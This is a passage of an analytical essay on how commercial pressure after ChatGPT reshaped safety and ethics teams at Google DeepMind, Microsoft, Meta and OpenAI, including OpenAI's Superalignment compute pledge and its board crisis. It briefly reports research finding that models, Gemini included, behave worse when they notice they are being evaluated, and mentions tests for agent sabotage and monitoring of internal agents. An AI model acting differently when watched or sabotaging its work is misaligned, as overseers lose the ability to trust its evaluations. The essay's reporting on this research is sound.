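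The slides and Gennai's remarks are strong evidence that ChatGPT led Google to shorten its reviews, because they date from the weeks after its launch and describe the change directly. They are weaker evidence of why the ethics staff had so little power to resist. Google had pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the leaders of its ethical AI team, in December 2020 and February 2021, after a dispute over research. More than a dozen current and former employees called that the turning point. Two employees said that even in 2023, ethics reviews of most products were almost entirely voluntary.

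General layoffs also played a part. In January 2023 Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced about 12,000 job cuts after a pandemic hiring spree and amid fears of a slowing economy. The responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programmes. Pichai told employees that the cuts would align staff with the company's highest priorities. The code red may therefore have influenced who left, but it does not explain why Alphabet was cutting jobs.

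### Brain and DeepMind become one lab

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Brain (part of Google Research) and DeepMind (a London lab it had bought in 2014). Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, became chief executive of the new Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in a note to employees that combining the talent in one team, backed by Google's computing resources, would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*). He also said the group would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly", and that its research would help power the next generation of products.

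That last aim was a change for DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* that people inside Google had typically seen DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might not apply directly to products. They described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. Two months earlier, Alphabet had announced that it would stop listing DeepMind among its "Other Bets", a category for investments with less immediate impact, because other parts of the company were using its technology.

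ChatGPT was probably the main reason Google merged the two groups when it did, but the cost of compute was a separate reason to merge them. If both had kept training large models, they would have had to divide the company's chips between them. That problem would have grown with the size of the models, whether or not a rival had a successful product.

The merger left responsible AI researchers in Google Research, under James Manyika, so it did not immediately bring them closer to the new models. Its effect on other researchers was clearer. In an interview for *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), a former DeepMind engineer said of colleagues who had joined before 2023: "Suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

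Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen employees in 2024. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, some researchers resented having to follow guidelines from above, and two people said the pressure was causing fatigue. Hassabis told Businessweek that generative AI behaved differently from normal technology products and called the experience "an interesting learning curve for all of us".

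### Google moves its safety teams, 2024

In early 2024 Google broke up the Responsible Innovation team that Gennai had founded, which checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. Gennai left, and 90% of the team moved to trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* noted that a Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. The transfer kept most of the staff in related jobs but left Google without a separate team to check its projects against its principles.

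Google DeepMind was expanding its safety work at the same time. In February 2024 it announced an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, led by Anca Dragan, a computer science professor who had worked on safety at the self-driving car company Waymo. It included a new team for AGI safety, alongside an existing alignment team in London. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024) linked the announcement to scrutiny from policymakers and to competition with OpenAI's Superalignment team. If competition was a factor, OpenAI's investment in long-term safety encouraged Google to invest too.

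That April, Pichai moved all the teams that build large models into Google DeepMind, along with the responsible AI teams from Google Research. Other responsibility teams had recently joined the central trust and safety group. In a note to employees, published as *Building for our AI future*, he said that putting "compute-intensive model building in one place" would simplify development and speed up progress. He said the responsible AI teams would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled", with clearer accountability. UKTN (2024) also described the aim as a more unified department that could efficiently bring safety research into development.

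A safety failure also preceded this change. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot, Bard's successor, from generating images of people because it was producing historically inaccurate pictures. Pichai promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more testing. His April note reported progress on similar measures, including standard launch requirements and more red-team testing. Competition explains why Google centralised model-building, but the image generator's failure explains the new attention to testing at least as well.

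The move also gave Google Research a clearer role in long-term work. Pichai assigned it computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science. Its researchers no longer had to build Google's largest models, which another part of the company now controlled.

Google DeepMind's long-term safety team grew by about 90% between the start of 2023 and August 2024. Its researchers reported that month, in *AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind*, that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. It still had only 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. A separate group, Gemini Safety, worked on safety training for current models.

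### Product teams join the lab

In October 2024 the team behind the Gemini app moved into Google DeepMind. Pichai (2024) said in *The AI opportunity* that this would improve feedback, get new models into the app faster and make post-training more efficient. The teams behind Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, which serve outside developers, followed in January 2025. Their product lead, Logan Kilpatrick, said the move would "accelerate the research to developer pipeline", according to Neowin's *More teams are merging into Google DeepMind* (2025).

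Neither announcement gave safety as a reason. After these moves, the lab that trained Gemini also ran the main products built on it, much as OpenAI had put researchers and engineers together on ChatGPT. In June 2025 Pichai also made Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, chief AI architect. In a memo seen by Reuters, Pichai said Kavukcuoglu would speed up the use of Google's models in its products. Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California and report to Pichai as chief AI architect, while still reporting to Hassabis as technology chief.

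Google's safety reporting fell behind its releases. In 2025 it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as a "preview" and published a six-page summary of the model three weeks later. British lawmakers wrote that the delay broke a commitment Google had made at an international summit and that the summary had no substantive detail on outside testing (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). A Google DeepMind spokesperson defended the company's approach. In 2023 Google had similarly called Bard an "experiment" and, according to employees, hoped the public would forgive the faults of products labelled that way.

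### Limits on publication

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish. According to Nolan's later summary of the report, the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The sources said the aim was to protect the company's lead. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a startup building AI tools for science, doubted that the lab would now release another project like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as readily.

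DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could still contribute to the wider research community.

Competition explains why Google DeepMind would embargo new techniques, since publishing them would help OpenAI or the Chinese lab DeepSeek, but it does not explain every restriction the researchers described. They said the lab had also held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and research that highlighted weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A paper on a rival's weaknesses reveals none of Google's methods, so withholding it suggests a wish to avoid conflict or embarrassment. Safety research is especially likely to be held back under such a rule because much of it consists of finding faults in models.

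The lab has still published some research of that kind. By July 2026, its AGI safety team had published a study showing that models, including Gemini, can behave worse when they notice they are being evaluated. Some of its other work remains unpublished for reasons other than secrecy. In 2024 a team member said that Gemini Safety rarely produced papers because its job was mainly to put existing techniques into practice. If the lab publishes fewer papers, the cause could therefore be secrecy, a move to practical work or both.

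### The leadership change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu, as senior vice president, took charge of Gemini development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams. The same day, Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, announced he was leaving to start a company.

Pichai and Hassabis gave the official reasons in notes to staff, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai said that Google had to speed up its work and stay at the frontier, and that Hassabis needed a role that let him concentrate on the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote that he felt AGI was close and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture". A Google spokesperson told Axios that the moves by Hassabis and Dean were not connected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).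 Google did not attribute the changes to delays in its models.

Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but it was still unreleased in August. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the company's failure to prioritise coding, Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. One said Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals moved ahead on coding and on agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Google had caught up enough by late 2025 for Gemini 3 to prompt a code red at OpenAI, but by then developer tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code were becoming the basis for a new group of products. If the engineer is right, Google's long response to OpenAI's unexpected success in chat contributed to its slow response to rivals' success with coding tools.

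A second engineer said Google generally reacted to underperformance with "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". Some staff thought the lab was losing independence because Kavukcuoglu did not receive Hassabis's old title. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving from London to California, and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had, over the preceding year, reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold paper. Some moved to projects related to Gemini, and others to genomics, enzyme design, nuclear fusion or Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Of the 29 researchers named on the AlphaFold2 paper, 13 had left DeepMind, according to the data firm Zeki. However, Zeki also found that the lab was gaining specialists in machine learning for science.

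Across research and advanced engineering, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. The focus on products does not explain all the departures. Employees mentioned the loss of open-ended research, but also high pay elsewhere, falling morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the lab's AI safety team, resigned in June over a deal that let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks. The notes from Pichai and Hassabis do not mention the safety teams, and Google announced no cuts to them.

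### Safety researchers move closer to Gemini

The best case for the reorganisations is that a safety technique has little effect until somebody puts it into a model that people use. The AGI safety team gave evidence for this in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). Its researchers helped add probes to Gemini to limit misuse. A probe is a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of, for example, a dangerous request. The researchers also worked with Google's security teams to monitor the company's internal AI agents, and built tests from real situations to see whether a model would sabotage its work.

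Such projects need cooperation from the people who build the product. Adding probes was complex because it affected many parts of Google's systems. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a production model has to satisfy "probably 100" constraints, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly affect the others. Researchers outside the lab would struggle to find out which changes work. But Shah's description also shows that safety researchers inside the lab have aims that a product team must balance against many others.

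The team had previously avoided problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor models of future risks. In the 2024 discussion, a member wrote that most practical safety work had little relevance to problems such as misalignment, and guessed that doing only that work would make research progress about ten times slower.

Shah and Farquhar attributed the change of approach to what they expected from AI, not to pressure to sell Gemini. They thought current models were now probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research that alignment methods would carry over. They also wanted to prepare in case Gemini models soon began doing AI research. Their new Deep Alignment group chooses projects that are likely to apply to future systems, then works with Gemini teams to put them into production.

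The timing supports their explanation. Google DeepMind had been building Gemini since 2023, but its safety team avoided Gemini's priorities for some time afterwards. The mergers probably made cooperation easier without forcing it. The researchers also continued some work with no obvious use in a current product, including mathematical research on debate, in which AI systems argue so that a weaker judge can find the truth.

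Shah and Farquhar were describing their own achievements in a post that also advertised jobs, and much of the production work they mentioned is unpublished. Their account is still good evidence that long-term safety doesn't always suffer when a researcher moves towards product work. Whether it benefits depends largely on whether future systems will resemble today's models, which the team now thinks is likely enough to act on.

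### Microsoft and Meta break up responsible-AI teams

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, so ChatGPT was a partner's success, but Microsoft also reduced its ethics staff. In March 2023 Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the technology newsletter Platformer that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft dismissed those seven during a round of 10,000 job cuts announced in January 2023.

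Microsoft made the larger cut before ChatGPT was released. After the cut, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Satya Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. The commercial promise of those models, which Microsoft could see in advance, probably prompted the cut, since ChatGPT's popularity came later. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had increased the number of people doing responsible AI work there and on product teams.

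Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information. Most members moved to its generative AI product group, which Meta had created that February, and others moved to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would still support that work across the company.

Meta had begun cutting costs earlier. It disbanded a separate Responsible Innovation team in September 2022 and announced about 21,000 layoffs between that November and the following March. The layoffs help explain why Meta had fewer people for this work, but it probably sent most of the remaining team to generative AI because of competition over chatbots. As at Google, the move may have given safety specialists more influence over products, but it also ended a team that could examine those products from outside.

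### The reaction to DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek reported training costs far below estimates for American labs. Within about a week, DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded on Apple's US store.

Meta had built its AI strategy on models that anyone could download, so a cheaper and stronger one from DeepSeek was a direct threat. The Information reported that Meta set up four "war rooms" of engineers. Two studied how DeepSeek had reduced the cost of training and running its models, one looked at the data it might have used, and another considered changes to Meta's Llama models. Meta did not cut its spending on compute. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, kept to the plan he had announced days before DeepSeek's app reached the top of the chart, which was for capital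 spending of $60 billion to $65 billion in 2025.

Sam Altman called DeepSeek's R1 impressive and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". On 31 January, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and made it available to free users. OpenAI had already planned to release it around then, so R1 did not determine the date, though it may have affected the terms of the release.

DeepSeek more clearly influenced OpenAI's policy on open models. Soon after R1 came out, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" in keeping its models closed, although he added that not everyone there agreed and that changing course was not the top priority. In the spring OpenAI announced that it would release a model for anyone to download. Altman postponed it in July for more safety tests, and OpenAI released two such models in August.

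## OpenAI's promise of 20% of compute and the end of its long-term safety teams, 2023–2024

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to long-term safety and created a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. By the end of May 2024, both men had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. There is strong evidence from former employees that the company never supplied the compute, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT's success was the reason.

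### The team's task

OpenAI expected RLHF, its main alignment method, to fail on superhuman systems because it relies on people to recognise a good answer, which they cannot reliably do when a system is much smarter than they are. For instance, a reviewer who cannot follow a long proof may reward one that only looks correct. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI set the goal of solving the core technical problems within four years and said a solution would have to convince other experts in machine learning and safety.

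The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of compute to have it work on aligning superintelligence. Training such a system would require other AI models to help people judge its work. Researchers would also have to learn how a model trained on tasks that people can check behaves on tasks that nobody can. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

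This work needed a lot of compute, so the promised 20% was an important part of the plan. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also said that most of the existing alignment team had joined Superalignment, so the new team was at first largely the old one with a new name, a more ambitious goal and a promise of resources.

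A less flattering account of its origin appeared in April 2026, in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation of Sam Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarised the investigation. According to extracts in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16*, Altman had been talking about endowing a prize, but in spring 2023 he began to argue for an in-house team instead. Leike told the reporters that the 20% pledge "was a pretty effective retention tool".

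If Leike is right, ChatGPT's success may have helped create the team. Many of OpenAI's alignment researchers were already unhappy about the quick release of GPT-4, and a large commitment to long-term safety gave them a reason to stay. But OpenAI also expected much stronger models and wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, which was reason enough to start such a team.

While it existed, the team published one notable result, a December 2023 paper on experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for human supervisors, and the stronger one for a future system that outperforms them. The experiments directly tested part of the plan on existing models. One person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

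### What 20% could mean

OpenAI worded its promise in two ways. In the introduction to the announcement, the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, the company offered "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The words "to date" limit the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. An AI lab's compute grows quickly, so a fixed amount soon becomes a small share of the total. The phrase "over the next four years" could mean that the team would have a fifth of the July 2023 capacity for all four years, or that it would receive one fifth in total, in instalments.

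The difference is large. OpenAI has not published its capacity, but suppose it had 100 units in the first year and tripled that each year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700 units. It would have had 4,000 unit-years to share out over the four years, where a unit-year is one unit used for one year.

| Reading of the pledge | Share of year one | Amount over four years | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
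| A fifth of all compute, every year | 20% | 800 unit-years | 20% |
| A fifth of all capacity under contract in July 2023 | 20% | 200 unit-years | 5% |
| 20 units, held for four years | 20% | 80 unit-years | 2% |
| 20 unit-years, spread evenly | 5% | 20 unit-years | 0.5% |
| 20 unit-years, mostly in year four | 2% | 20 unit-years | 0.5% |

If the team held 20 units throughout, it would have 20% of OpenAI's compute in the first year, 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth. Over the four years, it would get 80 of the 4,000 unit-years, or 2%. If OpenAI had instead promised the team 20 unit-years in total, spread evenly over the four years, the team would have 5 units each year, which is 5% of the first year's compute and about 0.2% of the fourth year's.

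"Secured" could also include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The second row of the table assumes that contracts signed by July 2023 would raise capacity to 300 units in year two and keep it there. Those contracts cover 1,000 unit-years, so a fifth is 200 unit-years.

A fifth of OpenAI's compute for four years would have been 40 times as much as the least generous interpretations of the promise allow. The team did not know which interpretation applied. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a person familiar with the team's work who said that there had never been clear metrics for calculating the 20%. One possibility this person listed was that the team would get 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

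### What the team received

OpenAI budgeted compute for each team and revised the budgets every quarter. About six people familiar with Superalignment told Kahn that the team's share never came close to 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute beyond their team's budget, but leaders routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

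Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it later told Farrow and Marantz that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Older chips do less work in the same time, so a percentage based on the number of chips would overstate what the team could do.

The team lasted about ten months, so these figures should be compared with the first year of the example. They are far below 20%, and also below the 5% that the team would have received in even instalments. Growth during the year narrows the second gap somewhat. If capacity had grown from 100 units at a steady rate that tripled it in a year, OpenAI would have had about 250 units after ten months, and 2% of that is 5 units. So on the most favourable assumptions, the team might have been getting an even instalment of the smallest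 possible promise by the very end. Otherwise, OpenAI could claim to have been on schedule only if it had planned to deliver most of the compute later, and it dissolved the team before doing so.

Both reports relied on unnamed people, some of whom may have spoken to both, so together they may have fewer than ten separate sources. But Leike complained publicly about compute in 2024, and Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher who testified to a US Senate committee, said that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". The team very likely got much less compute than its members had reason to expect.

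The New Yorker also reported that Leike took the matter to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI later said it was keeping its promise. In a 2024 letter posted by Senator Schatz's office, a group of US senators asked the company whether it would honour the 20% commitment and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating to safety. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the company rather than one team. Altman repeated this on 1 August 2024, promising "at least 20%" for safety efforts "across the entire company", NDTV reported.

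The 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon. In it, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. However, OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence and described work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT as separate. The 2024 version of the promise covers safety in general, so OpenAI could count the compute it used to make ChatGPT refuse abusive requests, and could reach 20% while using very little for work on superhuman systems. In the part of the reply about compute, Kwon did not say how much OpenAI had used for safety work.

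The researchers believed that OpenAI withheld the compute because it was saving its better hardware for activities that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Their suspicion was reasonable, since within days of ChatGPT's launch the company had taken compute from research to keep it running. But nobody has published the allocation records, so the chips that Superalignment wanted could have been serving ChatGPT's users or training the next model. OpenAI would have wanted a stronger model even if ChatGPT had been much less popular, because it was competing with Google and Anthropic. The evidence shows that leaders ranked other uses above long-term safety, but not how many of those uses were products.

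### The November 2023 board crisis

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, just over four months after the company announced Superalignment. Much of the staff rebelled, and Altman returned within a week. Many people saw the affair as a fight between safety and commerce, partly because several of the directors who voted to remove him were worried about advanced AI.

The directors have mostly described Sam Altman's removal as a matter of trust. Former board members testified at the Musk trial that they removed him over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, said in a deposition that the board doubted it could trust what Altman was telling it, Piedmont Exedra reported.

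Still, several of the disputes that damaged this trust concerned product releases. The outside directors had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter and of Microsoft's unapproved GPT-4 test in India from an employee. Murati also testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No", according to AI Directory. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. A faster release is a plausible motive for skipping a review, but Murati did not give a motive in her reported testimony.

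*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Altman had also criticised Helen Toner, another director, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. By then OpenAI had a reputation and a large business to protect, and a director's research could embarrass the company.

The crisis had a clearer effect on Superalignment than on OpenAI's product plans. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, then publicly regretted it and lost his seat on the board. He remained an employee until May 2024 but never came back to work. Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work after November and did not help direct it. They thought he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute.

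Five of these sources said that the team's problems with compute got worse after the crisis. Another disagreed, saying they had existed from the start. Both accounts can be true, and together they suggest that the crisis worsened an existing shortage. Part of the team's decline therefore had little to do with ChatGPT's popularity and came instead from the team's most powerful defender having taken the losing side in a fight with the chief executive.

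Toner and McCauley left the board too. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified in 2026 that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher who quit in April 2024, had begun to consider leaving before the crisis but said the directors' removal "sort of sealed the deal".

### Leike's resignation

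Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, the same week OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial. Leike resigned within days and was much more critical. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his posts, in which he wrote that safety had in recent years "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for "quite some time".

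Leike also wrote that his team had spent recent months "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other work.

Chips also caused friction that winter. In February 2024 The Wall Street Journal described Altman's idea for a chip venture that would need $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Many employees learned of it from the press. According to The New Yorker, when Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in", Leike messaged him to urge him not to suggest falsely that the effort had approval.

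Leike's account deserves a lot of weight because he led the team, described the problem as he left rather than years later, and several colleagues supported his claim about compute. He also spoke when OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees at risk of losing their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about this clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company would fix it. However, Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, and his phrase "shiny products" does not specify which products took which resources.

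GPT-4o is one possible example. Meyer reported that, according to people familiar with its release, staff had only nine days to test the model's safety. This was a deployment safety problem caused by a launch date. Superalignment had a different problem, since it needed compute for research that would neither delay nor improve a launch.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company's safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each model it released. They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn read this as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theoretical work on future ones.

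Superalignment had planned to run experiments on existing models, and did so in its December paper, so "theoretical" does not quite describe the work OpenAI was giving up. This work differed more from the testing that Altman and Brockman described in the risks it addressed. Testing each new model before release finds problems that people can recognise, while Superalignment was supposed to prepare for models whose mistakes people would miss. Pre-release testing also fits easily into a company that releases products often. An expert who expects each generation of AI to be only a little stronger than the last could reasonably prefer it, and OpenAI had made a similar argument for releasing models early.

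### How many long-term safety researchers left

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 that year. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) listed Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and the co-founder John Schulman among those who had left. Schulman, who had decided on ChatGPT's early release in 2022, went to Anthropic.

Kokotajlo said the departures were uncoordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up". He connected them to the company's growing focus on products and to a belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI but not ready for it. He could not speak for everyone who left, and he had been gone for four months himself, though he still had friends working on AGI safety there. He said some of the remaining Superalignment researchers had joined other teams where they could continue similar projects.

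Kokotajlo's estimate covered only people who worked on the risks of future systems, so some later reports were misleading when they said that half of OpenAI's safety staff had left. Safety Systems, the group responsible for released models, had more than 80 members in November 2024. The dates and definitions do not match exactly, but OpenAI seems to have had around five times as many people working on the safety of its current models as on AGI safety.

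Long-term safety researchers also seem to have become a smaller share of OpenAI's staff after 2022, though the comparison is rough. In August 2022, Jacob Hilton estimated that about 30 people, or a tenth of the staff, worked on alignment. By late 2024 OpenAI had about 2,000 employees, and 16 people would be less than 1% of them. Hilton's 30 included some researchers who worked on existing products, so the real fall was smaller than from 10% to under 1%. But even if only half of the 30 worked on future systems, their share would have dropped from about 5% to under 1%.

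Most of that fall came from growth in the rest of the company. If nobody had left, 30 people would still have been only 1.5% of 2,000. ChatGPT's success paid for much of the hiring that made long-term safety a small part of the company. Its part in the resignations is harder to establish, because they followed a board crisis, a broken promise about compute, a loss of trust in Altman and years of disagreement over products.

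OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. In May it had formed a safety and security committee to advise on critical decisions, and in August it added Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board. Goldman also noted that some prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, considered the danger from future AI overhyped. If they are right, OpenAI lost less when its safety researchers left.

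### The end of AGI Readiness

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, another team concerned with future systems. The team had advised executives and the board on whether OpenAI, and the world, could handle increasingly powerful AI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced at the same time that he was leaving after more than six years. He had earlier started OpenAI's programme of testing by outside experts and led work on its first system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and how the company tested for them.

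Brundage gave three reasons for leaving in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wanted to publish more freely and work on topics he had no time for at OpenAI. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen as less biased, when writing about AI policy. Finally, he felt he had done much of what he had set out to do, including telling executives and the board where the gaps were.

Brundage called OpenAI an exciting place to work, looked forward to more investment in "safety culture and processes", and did not accuse the company of neglecting safety. He also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and thought that OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree. Altman was among those who commented on drafts of the post, and OpenAI had offered to support Brundage's later work with money, compute credits and early access to models, according to Meyer. These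 ties could have softened what he wrote. Brundage had not decided whether to accept the offer, because it might compromise his independence.

His complaint about publishing was the one most closely connected with product success. OpenAI had become "so high-profile, and its outputs reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits, and had helped write OpenAI's, but he came to find them too restrictive. Kokotajlo described the same change more harshly, as a "chilling effect" on research about AGI risks, and said that communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what researchers could publish.

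ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, so the company had more to lose from a paper about the dangers of its own technology. This could damage long-term safety research even without a shortage of compute, because policy researchers need few chips but do need permission to publish.

Brundage said little about why OpenAI was dissolving the team. The team's economists moved to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, and the others went to various teams. Brundage was also transferring some projects to a new group, Mission Alignment. Meyer suggested that as OpenAI grew, it hired senior policy staff who took over parts of Brundage's job, as often happens to early employees of successful companies. Brundage did not say this, but it would fit the timing, and it could be true even if no one at OpenAI had turned against AGI safety.

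### Campbell's testimony and the Musk verdict

Campbell worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and left at the end of 2024. At the Musk trial in May 2026, she told the jury that members of the dissolved team could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but that she did not see a chance to do the work she wanted. She thought OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work.

OpenAI argued in its defence that the mission also needed money. TechCrunch reported that Campbell conceded under cross-examination that the mission probably required large funding. But Piedmont Exedra reported that she acknowledged OpenAI needed massive computing power for commercial products and added that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Campbell may have said both in answer to different questions. Building AGI is expensive, but a company that wants AGI to benefit humanity could pursue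 that aim in other ways.

If she did make the concession, it weakens the claim that OpenAI betrayed its mission simply by selling products, and it supports the company's stated reason in 2019 for taking investors. But it does not explain how OpenAI treated its Superalignment team, because by 2023 the company had a popular product and Microsoft's money, and had announced how much of its compute it would spend on the team's research.

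Other witnesses denied that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments. One of them, the company's "chief futurist", testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety, according to MLex.

The court did not decide who was right about this. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers not to discuss the dangers of AI to humanity, and said "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims (DW). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

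## What published safety research shows about the shift, 2020–2025

Counts of published research show that between 2020 and early 2025, companies published a growing amount on aligning and testing models before release, but very little on what happens once people use them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if popular products pull safety researchers towards the problems of today's users. Yet by late 2024, far more people at OpenAI worked on the safety of its released models than on AGI safety.

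Counting published papers avoids relying on the memories or loyalties of former employees. But the count includes only work that companies let researchers publish, and it depends heavily on how safety research is defined.

### Eighty papers from three labs

Delaney and colleagues collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large preprint server, where they looked for safety terms in titles and first authors from the three labs. They read the titles and abstracts themselves and put each paper in the one category that fit best. The final set had 80 papers, including some that an earlier version had missed because of a bug in the code.

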